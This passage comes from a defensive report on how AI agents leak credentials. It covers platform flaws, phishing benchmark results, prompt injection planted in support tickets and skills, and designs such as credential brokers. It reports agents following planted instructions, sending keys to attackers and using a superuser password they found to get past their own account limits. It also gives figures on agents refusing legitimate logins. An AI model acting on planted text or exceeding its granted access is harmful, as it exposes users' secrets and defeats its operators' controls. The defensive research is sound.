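RedAmon's routes for chat histories and stored credentials don't check who owns the data, which makes skipping the login check more serious. An attacker on the worker could read every user's conversations, including which systems they had tested and any passwords they had typed into the chat.

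The attacker could also make changes as another user. One route lists all registered users, and another saves a skill under whatever user ID the request contains. RedAmon then loads the skill into that user's later sessions, which puts the attacker's instructions in the model's context window each time. Restarting the platform doesn't remove the skill, because it is stored in the database.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that a worker should hold no secrets, because it doesn't need any. RedAmon's worker does use the key to communicate with the rest of the platform, but a key that permitted only that would have been enough. The paper doesn't mention a fix by RedAmon's developers or any attack outside the researchers' tests. If only one person uses an installation, the attacker gets that person's data, but if a security firm's staff share it, the attacker may get the records of all the firm's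 clients.

### What the three designs had in common

| | n8n | ServiceNow | RedAmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the secret was for | Signing session cookies | Identifying approved chat programs | Communication between the platform's parts |
| Where it was | In a file on the server | In every customer's system | In the worker's environment variables |
| What else the attacker needed | The user's ID, email address and password hash | The user's email address | Nothing to read data, a user ID to add a skill |
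| Whom he could act as | Any user of that server | Any user, at any customer with the connection active | Any user of that installation |
| Fix | An update that closed the file flaw | A new secret, and removal of the example agent | None reported |
| Known abuse | Attacks on decoy servers | None | None |

In each case the secret belonged to a program, but the system accepted it as proof of a person's identity. ServiceNow's secret could at most show that a message came from an approved chat program, and RedAmon's key that a request came from inside the platform. Yet both systems let anyone who had the secret choose which user to act as.

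n8n's login design was better. A signature can vouch for a user as long as only the server can produce it, and the cookie also had to match the user's record. The design failed because an outsider could read the server's files. n8n could therefore keep its cookie and repair the form. A new key alone wouldn't make RedAmon safe, because any program that obtained it could again skip the login check.

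The developers had also left each secret within reach of people they had no reason to trust. n8n's key was on the same disk as the code that handled public forms, and RedAmon's was in the container that connects to hostile systems. Every ServiceNow customer had a copy of the secret that protected the other customers. In TrendAI's demonstration, an agent that reads strangers' tickets could retrieve the tokens with one query.

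None of the three attacks used prompt injection, so making the models better at resisting it would not have prevented them. The AI components still mattered because n8n's chatbot let the attacker read the stolen files, ServiceNow's agent created an administrator account in response to an impersonated message, and the red-team agent ran the attacker's program.

The fixes also differ in whether they disable a secret that someone has already copied. When ServiceNow replaced its secret, the old one stopped working for everyone who had it. n8n's update stops attackers from reading the key, but a copy made before the update still produces valid signatures. The advisory tells users to update and doesn't mention replacing the key. After the company Pillar Security found two other serious flaws in n8n, it advised users to update and to replace the encryption key and all stored credentials, according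 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover*. That advice also makes sense for anyone who ran a vulnerable n8n server with a public form. Changing only the administrator's password would change the fragment and invalidate a forged cookie for that account, but an attacker with the key and a copy of the database could still forge one for every other user.

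## How often agents disclose credentials in tests

TrendAI got an agent to post login tokens in a support ticket but gave no success rate, and Chen and colleagues counted skills that leak credentials rather than conversations in which agents leaked them. Measuring how often agents disclose credentials requires running them through many tasks and counting the leaks, which Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) did for seven models in *CredLeakBench*.

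In the phishing tests, the agent has a user's passwords, and an attacker tries to get it to enter them on a fake login page. Fernhill's agent has a different weakness, because it can find other people's credentials in a database and reveal them in a chat. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the model sends a secret to someone who shouldn't have it.

### Counting leaks and false refusals

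The researchers invented 15 services, including banks and health portals, and filled a vault with made-up passwords, identity records and payment details. The agent could open pages and submit forms on a simulated web.

In the 512 directed scenarios, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in. In the 256 autonomous scenarios, the user asks it to sort an inbox and doesn't mention logging in. One of the emails is either a phishing message or a genuine request from a service.

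Half the scenarios in each setting are legitimate. Each phishing scenario has a legitimate twin with the same service, wording and security guidance but the genuine address. Without the legitimate scenarios, an agent that never logged in anywhere would get a perfect score.

A run counts as a leak if the agent submits at least one value from the vault to the phishing page. The researchers checked this in the server's log rather than relying on the agent's own account. A false refusal is a legitimate run in which the agent submits no form, for any reason. The table gives averages over three runs.

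| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, inbox | False refusals, inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
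| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked in both settings. The two with the highest rates, Qwen and Llama, are small models that a company can run on its own machines.

All seven leaked less when sorting an inbox, but they also completed fewer genuine logins. Opus 4.8 is the extreme case. Its leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. One way to combine the two is to average the share of phishing runs without a leak and the share of legitimate runs with a submitted form:

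(98.2% + 11.7%) / 2 ≈ 55%

Opus 4.8 scored only slightly above the 50% that an agent would get by never logging in when it was tested in the inbox. It scored 81% in the directed setting.

The term "false refusal" is a little unfair here. The user only asked for a sorted inbox, so an agent that reports a request from the bank and leaves the login to the user has arguably done its job, and many people would want an assistant to do this. In a related set of inbox tests, Opus 4.8 flagged the problem in 722 of 768 phishing scenarios and ignored it in the other 46.

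Some phishing sites had a second page that asked for more personal details. Agents that submitted the login usually filled in this page too, so a leaked password often came with identity and financial data that an attacker might use to get past another company's support desk.

### The warning signs that agents miss

Each phishing scenario contained one of eight warning signs. Their effect varied widely, as these directed-setting leak rates for four of the models show:

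| Warning sign | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right address, but an unencrypted connection | 87.5% | 90.6% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Right name with the wrong ending, like .net for .com | 34.4% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 75.0% |
| A numerical IP address instead of a name | 6.2% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| One service's page at another service's address | 15.6% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 81.2% |
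| The service's name in front of an unrelated domain | 9.4% | 21.9% | 37.5% | 81.2% |
| A look-alike character in the name | 0.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| A one-letter misspelling | 6.2% | 9.4% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| A certificate warning before the login form | 0.0% | 9.4% | 56.2% | 81.2% |

Nearly every model leaked passwords most often when the connection was unencrypted, but this isn't ordinary phishing, because the address is real. An attacker has to intercept the traffic to get the password, for instance on a shared Wi-Fi network, and can't get it just by sending emails. Ahmed and colleagues count this as a leak because they treat the real address as safe only over a valid encrypted connection. The rule is sensible, but it raises the headline rates. The certificate warning also appears at the real address. Across the six signs that involve a wrong address, the average leak rate is about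 12% for Sonnet 5, 25% for Opus 4.8 and 75% for Llama.

GPT-5-mini leaked credentials at exactly the same rate for five different signs. The address probably had little effect in those scenarios, and the user's wording or the security guidance determined the outcome.

### Address checks and cautious wording

The directed results average four levels of security support: no guidance, general safety advice, the official domain with an instruction to compare it, and a tool that made the comparison. The averages therefore understate how often an agent without help leaks credentials. With no guidance, Opus 4.8 leaked them in 46.9% of phishing runs. With general safety advice, it leaked them in 53.6%, so the advice didn't help.

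Giving the agent the official domain and telling it to compare domains reduced both leaks and false refusals in five of the seven models. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell to 12.0%, and its false refusals fell from 18.8% to zero. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its false refusals fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. Llama still leaked in 71.9% of runs and refused more genuine logins than before.

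Opus 4.8 probably still leaked in 12% of runs because one phishing scenario in eight used the real address over an unencrypted connection, which passes a comparison of domains. An agent that caught every wrong address but fell for all of those scenarios would leak in 12.5% of runs, which is exactly Sonnet 5's rate. The comparison may therefore have stopped almost all of the ordinary phishing against these two models.

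Agents that weren't given the official domain had a harder task than they might have in practice. The services were fictional, so a model couldn't know their addresses from its training, as it might know a large bank's. The leak rates could therefore be too high for well-known companies. This problem matters less for a small shop like Fernhill, whose address a model may never have seen.

The user's wording also changed the results. When the user asked the agent to make sure the site was genuine first, GPT-5-mini leaked in 9.4% of directed phishing runs, compared with 59.9% for a neutral request, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. In the inbox setting, the five commercial models completed at most 4.2% of genuine logins when the request was cautious. The agents were partly following instructions, since some of the cautious requests told them to stop if the site didn't check out,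 and half of the agents had no official address to check against. In directed runs, cautious wording lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate from 56.2% to 18.8% with no false refusals.

In the directed setting, urgent requests caused fewer leaks than neutral ones for every model except Llama. Opus 4.8 leaked in 25.0% of urgent runs and 44.3% of neutral ones. Urgency is a well-known sign of a scam, so it may have made the models more cautious, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

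### When the bill is real but the link is fake

A phishing email may concern something the user really has to deal with, such as an unpaid bill. Another set of scenarios tested whether an agent could ignore the fake link and log in through the genuine site. The agent could find a trusted address in the vault or in an older email. A run counted as a recovery only if the right password reached the genuine site and nothing from the vault reached the fake one.

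Recovery was rare across the 672 scenarios. GPT-5-mini recovered most often, in 27.7% of them, leaked in another 10.4%, and did neither in the rest. Opus 4.8 never leaked and never recovered. Llama recovered in 8.2% and leaked in 42.6%. In 12 runs on the full set of 768 scenarios, Qwen logged in at the genuine site and then gave data to the fake one.

The agents did better when they had less to work out. GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of scenarios with a complete login link in the vault, but in only 17.3% when an old email contained just the domain. An instruction to release data only to official domains raised Gemini's recovery rate from 2.2% to 34.4%, yet hardly changed GPT-5-mini's. Opus 4.8 had the best result for keeping passwords safe, but not for a user who expected the agent to deal with the bill.

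### Tests with other attackers

Other researchers have measured leaks from different kinds of agents. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, tested agents that run shell commands, while Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Personal agents such as OpenClaw are the subject of Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, examined agents that divide a task among themselves. Their rates can't be ranked against each other, because both the attacker and the definition of failure differ:

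| Test | Who the attacker is | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Someone who runs a fake page or intercepts traffic | The agent submits data from the vault | 19.9% to 76.7% when the user asks for a login |
| Luo and colleagues | The user, such as a dishonest employee | The agent completes a credential-access attack | 56.82% on average |
| Ding and colleagues | Someone who runs a phishing site | The agent does something harmful there in at least one of three runs | 57.8% to 100% for single agents |
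| Niu and colleagues | An outsider who exploits an honest user's request | Marked credentials leave the agent through an unauthorized channel | 4.8% to 67.8% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Nobody in half the scenarios, otherwise an outsider or a compromised component | One agent sends another private data that the task doesn't require | 68.8% |

The shell-command test comes closest to Dana asking Fernhill's agent for session tokens, because the attacker instructs the agent but can't run commands himself. Credential access had the highest average success rate of the ten kinds of attack goal tested. Luo and colleagues think this may be because such requests resemble routine information gathering or security audits. However, there were probably only 11 credential-access tasks, since the published success rates for individual agents are all multiples of one eleventh.

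The desktop test looks much worse than CredLeakBench partly because of how it counts. Claude 4.5 Opus failed in at least one of three runs on 57.8% of the 64 phishing tasks. If every task were equally difficult and the runs were independent, that would mean a failure rate of 25% per run:

1 − (1 − 0.25)³ ≈ 0.578

If the agent instead failed on the same tasks every time, its rate per run would be 57.8%. The true rate is between the two. Opus 4.8's rate of 31.2% in the directed setting falls in that range, although the model, tools and pages were different.

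Splitting the work between agents raised the failure rate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 75.0% of the phishing tasks when it worked alone and on 96.9% when one copy planned the work and another carried it out. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the planner breaking the task into small steps that no longer look dangerous.

For personal agents, the result depends heavily on how one counts partial leaks. Niu and colleagues planted credentials with unique markers and looked for them in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages, saved memory and log files. They report a successful attack in 8.2% of the relevant tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw. Opus 4.6 also averaged 0.67 on their safety score, which starts at 1 and falls with the number and importance of the leaked credentials. By the paper's definition of that score, the agent must have leaked some credential in at least a third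 of the tasks.

Whether a hardened version of OpenClaw is safer can also depend on the measure. With Opus 4.6, the attack rate doubled to 17.1%, but the safety score improved to 0.94. The model leaked far less in total, even though more tasks counted as successful attacks. GPT-5.4 improved on both measures, with its attack rate falling from 67.8% to 14.4%. Some leaks moved to the hardened version's notification tool, which has a required text field where some models put the credential.

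The rate for messages between agents is the hardest to apply to logins. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly with personal and business data such as diagnoses and salaries. They counted unnecessary data in an internal message as a leak even if no outsider could read the message. Only 27.2% of the final replies leaked data. Most of the leaks they detected were also paraphrases, and an attacker can't log in with a paraphrased session token. However, a credential in an internal message enters a second agent's context window, where it may leak again.

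Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe small trials at Okta, which sells login and identity software, but give no rates. In one trial, with no attacker or planted text, they asked an agent to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for homemade pies. The form asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent put its entire credential store into the email field, including a password, an API key and a GitHub access token.

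That agent ran on a small model designed to work without the usual safeguards. Either the model's size or its lack of safeguards could be the cause, because Okta doesn't report the same test with a comparable model that had its safeguards. Claude did better in some of Okta's trials but not all. In one, the attacker had taken over the Telegram account that the user used to control the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed to show a login token only on the user's own screen. The attacker then reset the conversation, and the agent, which no longer had any record of the token, sent the attacker a screenshot that included it. In another trial, an agent gave out a refresh token and immediately warned that the user should cancel it.

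### A superuser's password in a database table

No test published by November 2026 seems to measure how often an agent queries a table of stored credentials and gives them to an unauthorized person. The closest, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), measures how often agents use such a credential themselves.

The researchers built a fictional shop, gave the agent a database account with limited permissions and left a superuser's name and password in a settings table. They then assigned the agent ordinary tasks, such as tidying up old data. They ran 4,032 such trials with four small open-weight models. The agent queried the settings table in 384 trials, the password appeared in a tool result in 106, and the agent logged in with the password in 24.

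Eighteen of those 24 logins came from one task, adding a required field to the orders table. The agent's limited account lacked permission, so the database rejected the change. The agent then searched the other tables, found the password and made the change as superuser. It had in effect dumped a credential and bypassed its account's limits, with no attacker involved.

Agents that saw the password used it about a quarter of the time. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 such trials and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34, while the other two models saw it only twice in total and never used it. Kaya and colleagues counted these cases after seeing their first results. The task they had designed to tempt the agents produced no logins with the password in 288 trials, because the agents never found it. In 127 of those trials, the agents guessed at other accounts instead, and the database refused every attempt.

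For Fernhill, the 106 trials in which the password reached the context window matter more than the 24 logins. Nobody had asked for a password, but it could then leak in a reply or to the model's provider. The 2.6% rate applies only to these tasks and these small models.

The same study tests a planted instruction much like the stranger's ticket at Fernhill. The user asks for a summary of recent support notes, and one note tells automated assistants to delete cancelled orders. On the four databases the researchers group as SQL systems, agents that read the note followed it in 35% to 48% of trials. An instruction to reveal tokens might succeed more or less often.

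*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tests whether agents disclose data from a private table, but the table holds US Social Security numbers, which aren't login credentials except where a company uses them to verify callers. The attacker hides instructions in a text field of a public table. When the database agent reads that field, it can fetch the private numbers and have them emailed to the attacker.

Other tests examine the query rather than the reply. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) checks whether a model's query stays within the permissions of the person asking. It notes that a query can read forbidden tables even when the question is permitted. An agent would do the same if it fetched everything on file about Dana to answer a question about her tent. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) measures leakage of forbidden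 columns, which could hold password hashes.

Checking queries one at a time can miss a leak. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes agents that combine the results of several permitted queries into an answer that reveals protected information. This is a bigger problem for personal details than for session tokens, because a single row contains the whole token.

### Repeated attempts

Opus 4.8's leak rate of 1.8% in the inbox setting may seem low enough to ignore. But phishing emails cost almost nothing to send. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one leak from 50 independent emails is

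1 − (1 − 0.018)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60

An attacker would have a better than even chance of obtaining a credential after 39 emails. Ten emails would give a 90% chance against GPT-5.6-luna, which leaked credentials in 20.3% of inbox runs.

These figures assume independent attempts, but some scenarios are much harder for the agent than others. Luo and colleagues made five attempts at each of their tasks. For the agents they tested this way, the average success rate was about 27.7% for one attempt and 42.2% for at least one success in five. If the tasks had been equally easy and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 80%. Many of the tasks evidently failed all five times, so repeating them did not help the attacker.

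Opus 4.8's 1.8% is likewise an average over scenarios with different leak rates. In the inbox results by warning sign, it leaked in 12.5% of scenarios with an unencrypted connection and in none of the others. If these rates are accurate, the 60% figure is too high for an attacker who sends 50 emails with misspelled addresses, who would get nothing. It is too low for one who intercepts unencrypted traffic in all 50 attempts, who would almost certainly get a password.

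An attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Luo and colleagues found that presenting a malicious task as a hacking competition raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code from 21.6% to 50.0% on tasks that named a specific attack technique. An attacker can test different framings on their own copy of the agent, where the victim can't see the failures.

Repeated attempts can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Kirk and Daly noticed that Claude models often became suspicious after repeated attempts and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat, although an attacker may be able to start a new one. Fifty similar emails may also trigger a spam filter or alert the user.

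If an agent resists all 112 phishing scenarios in a test, its true leak rate could still be as high as 2.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once.

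## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

An attacker who can keep trying has some chance of extracting a secret, however low the agent's leak rate is. But the agent can't leak a secret that never enters its context window and that none of its tools can fetch.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why developers shouldn't rely on the model alone to protect credentials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, and the employee ran it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of AWS access keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's classifiers compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Blocking either the outgoing request or access to the key file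 would have stopped the leak regardless of who wrote the prompt.

### Moving credentials out of the agent's database

Fernhill's developers can start by moving the sessions table and the password hashes to a separate login database. Only the web server needs an account there, to check logins, so the agent's tools get none. If planted text then makes the model generate a query for session tokens, the query fails because the agent's database no longer has the sessions table.

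Denying the agent's account access to those tables and columns would stop the same leak without moving them to a separate database. But a separate database is safer when the shop's system changes. Suppose a developer later adds a table of password reset links. The agent can't read the table if it's in the login database, but may be able to if it's in a shared database and somebody once gave the agent's account permission to read everything.

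Developers also have to look for credentials outside the login tables. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents with limited accounts found a superuser's password in a settings table and logged in with it. Restricting an account does little if it can read the password of a more privileged one.

Moving tables doesn't protect passwords that customers paste into tickets. To protect those, the developers need to limit which tickets the agent can read and where it can send the text.

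### Functions tied to the logged-in user

The general query tool lets the model choose the tables, columns and rows. Fernhill can replace it with a few narrow functions that each run a query a developer wrote in advance.

| Function | What the model supplies | What the program adds | What the database returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status, for customers | An order number | The customer number from the login session | Items, status and delivery date |
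| My tickets, for customers | Nothing | The customer number from the login session | The customer's own messages and the replies |
| Open ticket, for staff | A ticket number | The staff member's user number and role | The text of one ticket |
| Reply to ticket, for staff | The text of the reply | The number of the ticket that is open | A confirmation |

When Dana asks about her tent again, the data takes a different route:

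1. Her browser sends her question and her session token to the web server.
2. The web server looks up the token in the login database and finds her customer number. It doesn't pass the token any further.
3. The model receives her question and the descriptions of the functions. It outputs a call to the order-status function with an order number.
4. The program adds Dana's customer number and runs the prepared query, which selects the row where

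order number = value from the model, and customer number = value from the login session

5. The database returns the delivery date, and the model writes the reply.

If the model supplies another customer's order number, no row meets both conditions. A stranger who found Dana's order number on a parcel label can log in only as himself, so the function won't return the address he needs to pass as Dana.

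The program must send the value the model supplies to the database as data and never paste it into the query text. Otherwise, an "order number" could contain extra database commands. TrendAI's demonstration exploited a similar mistake in an MCP server that passed on the model's text unchanged.

The customer number must come from a login that the server has checked. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a related case, in which an MCP server gives out a handle, such as a shopping cart number, that the model sends back with later calls. The server must not treat possession of the handle as authentication, and it should tie each handle to a user ID from a verified token, not one the client supplies. A Fernhill order number needs the same treatment.

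Developers can still get this wrong outside the model. In *Per-User Agent Auth*, Hightower warns against taking the user's ID from an unverified header, a labelled value that the browser sends with each request. Anyone can change what their browser sends. If Fernhill trusted that value, a customer could read Dana's orders by changing the ID number, without misleading the model.

Narrow functions make the agent less flexible. A customer who asks which of her purchases are still under warranty will get no answer until a developer writes a function for it. A compromise is to let the agent write its own queries on a few harmless tables and use row-level security to limit the results to the logged-in customer's rows.

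Staff are harder to protect because they need to read messages from many customers. If the agent summarises twenty tickets in one conversation, its context window can contain both a password from one ticket and a stranger's planted instructions from another. The instructions could lead the model to put the password in its reply to the stranger. Fernhill can prevent this by starting a new context for each ticket the agent answers and leaving out the reply function when the agent only summarises.

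### What a credential broker does

Some credentials can't be moved away from the agent, because its tools need them. Fernhill's phone notifications, for example, require an API key with every request. A credential broker is a component outside the model that adds the key to each request, so the key never reaches the model. The key stays in a vault, a secret store that the agent can't read.

1. The model names an action. It outputs a call to notify the customer about an order, with the wording of the message. The call contains no key, or at most a placeholder.
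2. The broker checks the request. It compares the destination with the addresses approved for this key and checks whether the agent may take this action for this user.
3. The broker takes the key from the vault and adds it to the request.
4. The broker sends the request to the notification service.
5. The service responds. The broker removes any copy of the key from the response and passes on the rest, which enters the context window as a tool result.

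With this design, a developer has no reason to put the key in the system prompt, the tool schema or a configuration file. The key also stays out of transcripts and agent memory. In Moore's experiment, the thieves who copied prompts at inference providers would have found no key in them.

The check in step 2 compares addresses in code, because many agents fail to do so themselves. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling agents to compare addresses reduced leaks and false refusals in most models, but this still relied on the model to make the comparison. Nearly every model they tested also sent passwords over unencrypted connections. The broker that OpenAI describes in its developer documentation supplies secrets only over encrypted connections.

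The broker must also be the model's only route to the network. *Improving coding agent harness* (joe-b-security, 2026), from a personal security blog, describes a coding agent that won't start with its broker unless the operating system blocks all other network access. Without that block, the model could bypass the broker's checks by contacting the outside service directly.

### Brokers from AI companies and cloud providers

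Anthropic and OpenAI both offer brokers for agents that run on their servers. The agent's commands run in an isolated sandbox, where an environment variable holds a placeholder instead of the key. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the real key is added to the request only at the network boundary. If the NordLayer assistant had listed its environment variables in such a sandbox, it would have exposed only placeholders for the keys in the vault.

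OpenAI's version has one list of hosts the sandbox may contact and a second list of those that may receive the key. For example, an agent may need to read a public website for a task, but that website should not receive Fernhill's notification key.

Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, puts a similar broker on the developer's machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy outside the sandbox matches each request to a declared service and writes the header that contains the key.

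Google Cloud's *Auth manager overview* describes a vault and "authentication broker" for services such as GitHub and Jira. In one arrangement described in the *Agent Identity overview*, a gateway between the agent and the service decrypts the user's credentials, so the agent never has them in raw form.

Amazon's vault also keeps each user's credentials separate. According to AWS's *Identity terminology*, only the agent and user pair that originally obtained a credential can retrieve it. If Dana lets an agent read her calendar, the same agent can't use her token while working for someone else. This separation depends on identifying the user, and in an AWS walkthrough the process starts with the user signing in to the web application.

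These systems differ in whether the agent's tools ever hold the real secret:

| Broker | Where the secret joins the request | What the agent's code can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, environment variables | At the network boundary | A placeholder |
| OpenAI, environment variables | In a network proxy | A placeholder |
| Docker | In a proxy outside the sandbox | A fixed string in place of the key |
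| AWS AgentCore Identity, as Hightower describes it | In the code of the tool | The real token, though the model can't see it |

In sample code from Google Cloud, as in the AWS design, the framework that runs the agent passes the user's credential to the tool's code, and the model neither supplies nor receives it. But the tool has the real token, so one leftover print statement could put it in the context window. Chen and colleagues found printed credentials in most of the negligently written skills they reviewed, which makes this a serious weakness. A proxy at the network boundary avoids the problem because the tool has only a placeholder to print.

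A vault concentrates secrets in one place, and a company that moves its keys into a hosted vault has to trust whoever runs it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets users had stored there and advised them to replace their credentials. The disclosure doesn't establish that attackers used any of the secrets.

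### MCP's rules on passing tokens on

A broker can't protect a token that one program passes to another. Suppose a Fernhill staff member uses an agent with an MCP server that tracks parcels. Her agent program sends the server a token that identifies her, and the server then has to contact the delivery company. The simplest code would forward her token to the company, but MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

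Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), tokens should travel as follows:

1. The agent program asks the login service for a token and names the MCP server it is for.
2. The MCP server checks that the token was issued for it and rejects any other.
3. If the MCP server needs to call the delivery company, it gets a separate token from the delivery company's own login service.

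Someone who steals the staff member's token from the parcel server can't use it at an accounting service that makes the same check. With passthrough, one stolen token might work at both, and the delivery company's logs could show the wrong source for each request, which would make a theft harder to investigate.

MCP programs must name the intended server when they request a token, but the token is limited to that server only if the login service supports this.

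Some developers still want passthrough because many companies' internal services read the user's original token to decide which records to return, according to Apollo GraphQL, which makes software for connecting company data to applications. Apollo also complains that MCP lacks clear guidance on how the user's identity should reach these services. Developers who obey the rule by using one shared service account give every request the same permissions, which is the problem Fernhill had with its database.

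A separate token for each user solves this where the internal service can issue one. The MCP server then holds a token that works only at that service and still carries the staff member's permissions. Older services that can't issue such tokens need a program in front of them to check each user's permissions.

### How well isolation works in tests

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker sold by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran two sets of checks from inside the sandbox, one with a GitHub key and one with a key for FRED, an economic data service.

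The GitHub request succeeded, although the code that sent it had no key. The researchers then looked for the key in 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, and didn't find it. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. None returned the key, so the broker hadn't sent it to them. All 16 checks had the expected security outcome.

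The FRED request failed because the broker put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the failure didn't lower the security score. But only one of the two connections worked, so a broker can be secure and still not let the agent finish its task.

This test only checked whether the basic mechanism worked. The researchers didn't have an attacker try to mislead an agent, so they report no attack success rate, and two connections are too few to calculate a task completion rate. They also didn't test what happens if an approved service redirects the request or is compromised. They say the most valuable next step is to run a standard prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses a broker.

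Their own risk ratings suggest what such a benchmark would find. They scored each threat from 1 to 25, before and after adding the broker. These are the judgments of people who sell the product:

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into the prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent's code finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| Planted text misleads the agent | 25 | 12 |
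| The key has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

### Misuse without disclosure

A misled agent can still ask the broker to act. Planted text in a Fernhill ticket might lead the agent to tell customers that their accounts are locked and that they should call a certain number. Because the destination is approved, the broker adds the key and sends the messages. The attack works even though the attacker never learns the key.

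The small open-source agent project dvergr, which has its own broker, calls this the "use-not-read" problem. Fernhill can reduce it by limiting what each action can do. The notification function could accept only an order number and a choice of three standard messages, and the broker could allow one message per order per day. The most an attacker could then do is send Dana a premature message about her tent.

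For actions that can't be limited like this, such as refunds, the broker can wait for a person's approval. The request should go outside the conversation, since ServiceNow's agent asked for approval in the same chat that the attacker controlled. Requests should also be rare, because Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew.

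Misuse of a stored key can also expose a new one. If the broker holds a key that can create other keys, a misled agent can request a new key. The service returns it in the response, and the broker won't recognise it because it was never in the vault. A broker therefore protects an administrator's key much less than people might expect of a vault.

### Ways a broker can leak the secret

Some services repeat part of a failed request in the error message to help programmers find the mistake, and that part may include the key. The brokers in dvergr and in joe-b-security's agent search the response for secrets before it reaches the model. According to *Authenticate with vaults*, Anthropic's substitution works only on outgoing requests. A service that repeated the request's headers would presumably return the real key to the sandbox.

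Anthropic warns that some programs use a stored secret to obtain a session token, which arrives in the sandbox in readable form. It advises developers to make this exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker can mask such tokens, but it has an option to switch the masking off.

A loose list of allowed destinations is more dangerous. Anthropic lets developers either name specific hosts or choose an "unrestricted" setting. Anthropic's *Credentials* explains that under the unrestricted setting, only the sandbox's network policy limits where the secret can go. If that policy is also open, an attacker could plant text that gets the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the broker would replace it with the real key on the way.

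Even an approved host can be unsafe if the broker fills in placeholders anywhere in the request. Suppose an agent has a key for Notion, a note-taking service, and planted text tells it to write the placeholder on a shared page. If the broker substitutes keys in the request body, the page will contain the real key. Anthropic lets developers restrict substitution to headers and calls this the narrower configuration, but the default allows substitution in both headers and the body. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation to use the header.

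Approved hosts can also receive other stolen data. In PromptArmor's attack, Claude Cowork uploaded files to Anthropic using the attacker's key. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that lets a request through only if it carries the token issued for that session.

A broker does not protect copies of the secret stored elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Runtime model* warns that the agent can still use its file and shell tools to read a plaintext credential left on disk. A company that adopts a broker should also delete the old copies or, better, replace the secret.

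Finally, somebody has to configure the broker. *Secrets and Variables*, a documentation page from the software company Solace, points out that whoever publishes a skill for the company's agents chooses both the credentials the skill uses and the addresses it contacts. A malicious publisher could therefore write a skill that sends them a key through the broker. Companies need to restrict who can publish skills as carefully as they restrict who can read the vault.

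### Filters and instructions

An output filter searches the agent's text for secrets and removes them. It can look for patterns, such as the fixed letters at the start of many API keys, or for the exact values of secrets it already has.

A pattern filter would catch most session tokens, which are long random strings. It might also block tracking numbers, which customers need. And it would miss a message such as "try Biscuit2019, I use it everywhere", because nothing in the format marks "Biscuit2019" as a password.

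An exact-value filter can recognise any password it has on file, however ordinary. It suits a broker, which already holds the secrets. But it can't catch a password that isn't on file, such as one a customer typed into a ticket. It also misses a known secret that the model has re-encoded or split into pieces, as when Claude spelled out a user's name link by link in Ayush Paul's test.

Filters do lower the risk. The two scanners that Apiiro's files were tested against missed secrets in about 19% of them. Suppose a filter on an agent missed the same share, and the agent leaked in 2.6% of attempts. The chance of at least one leak in 50 independent attempts would be

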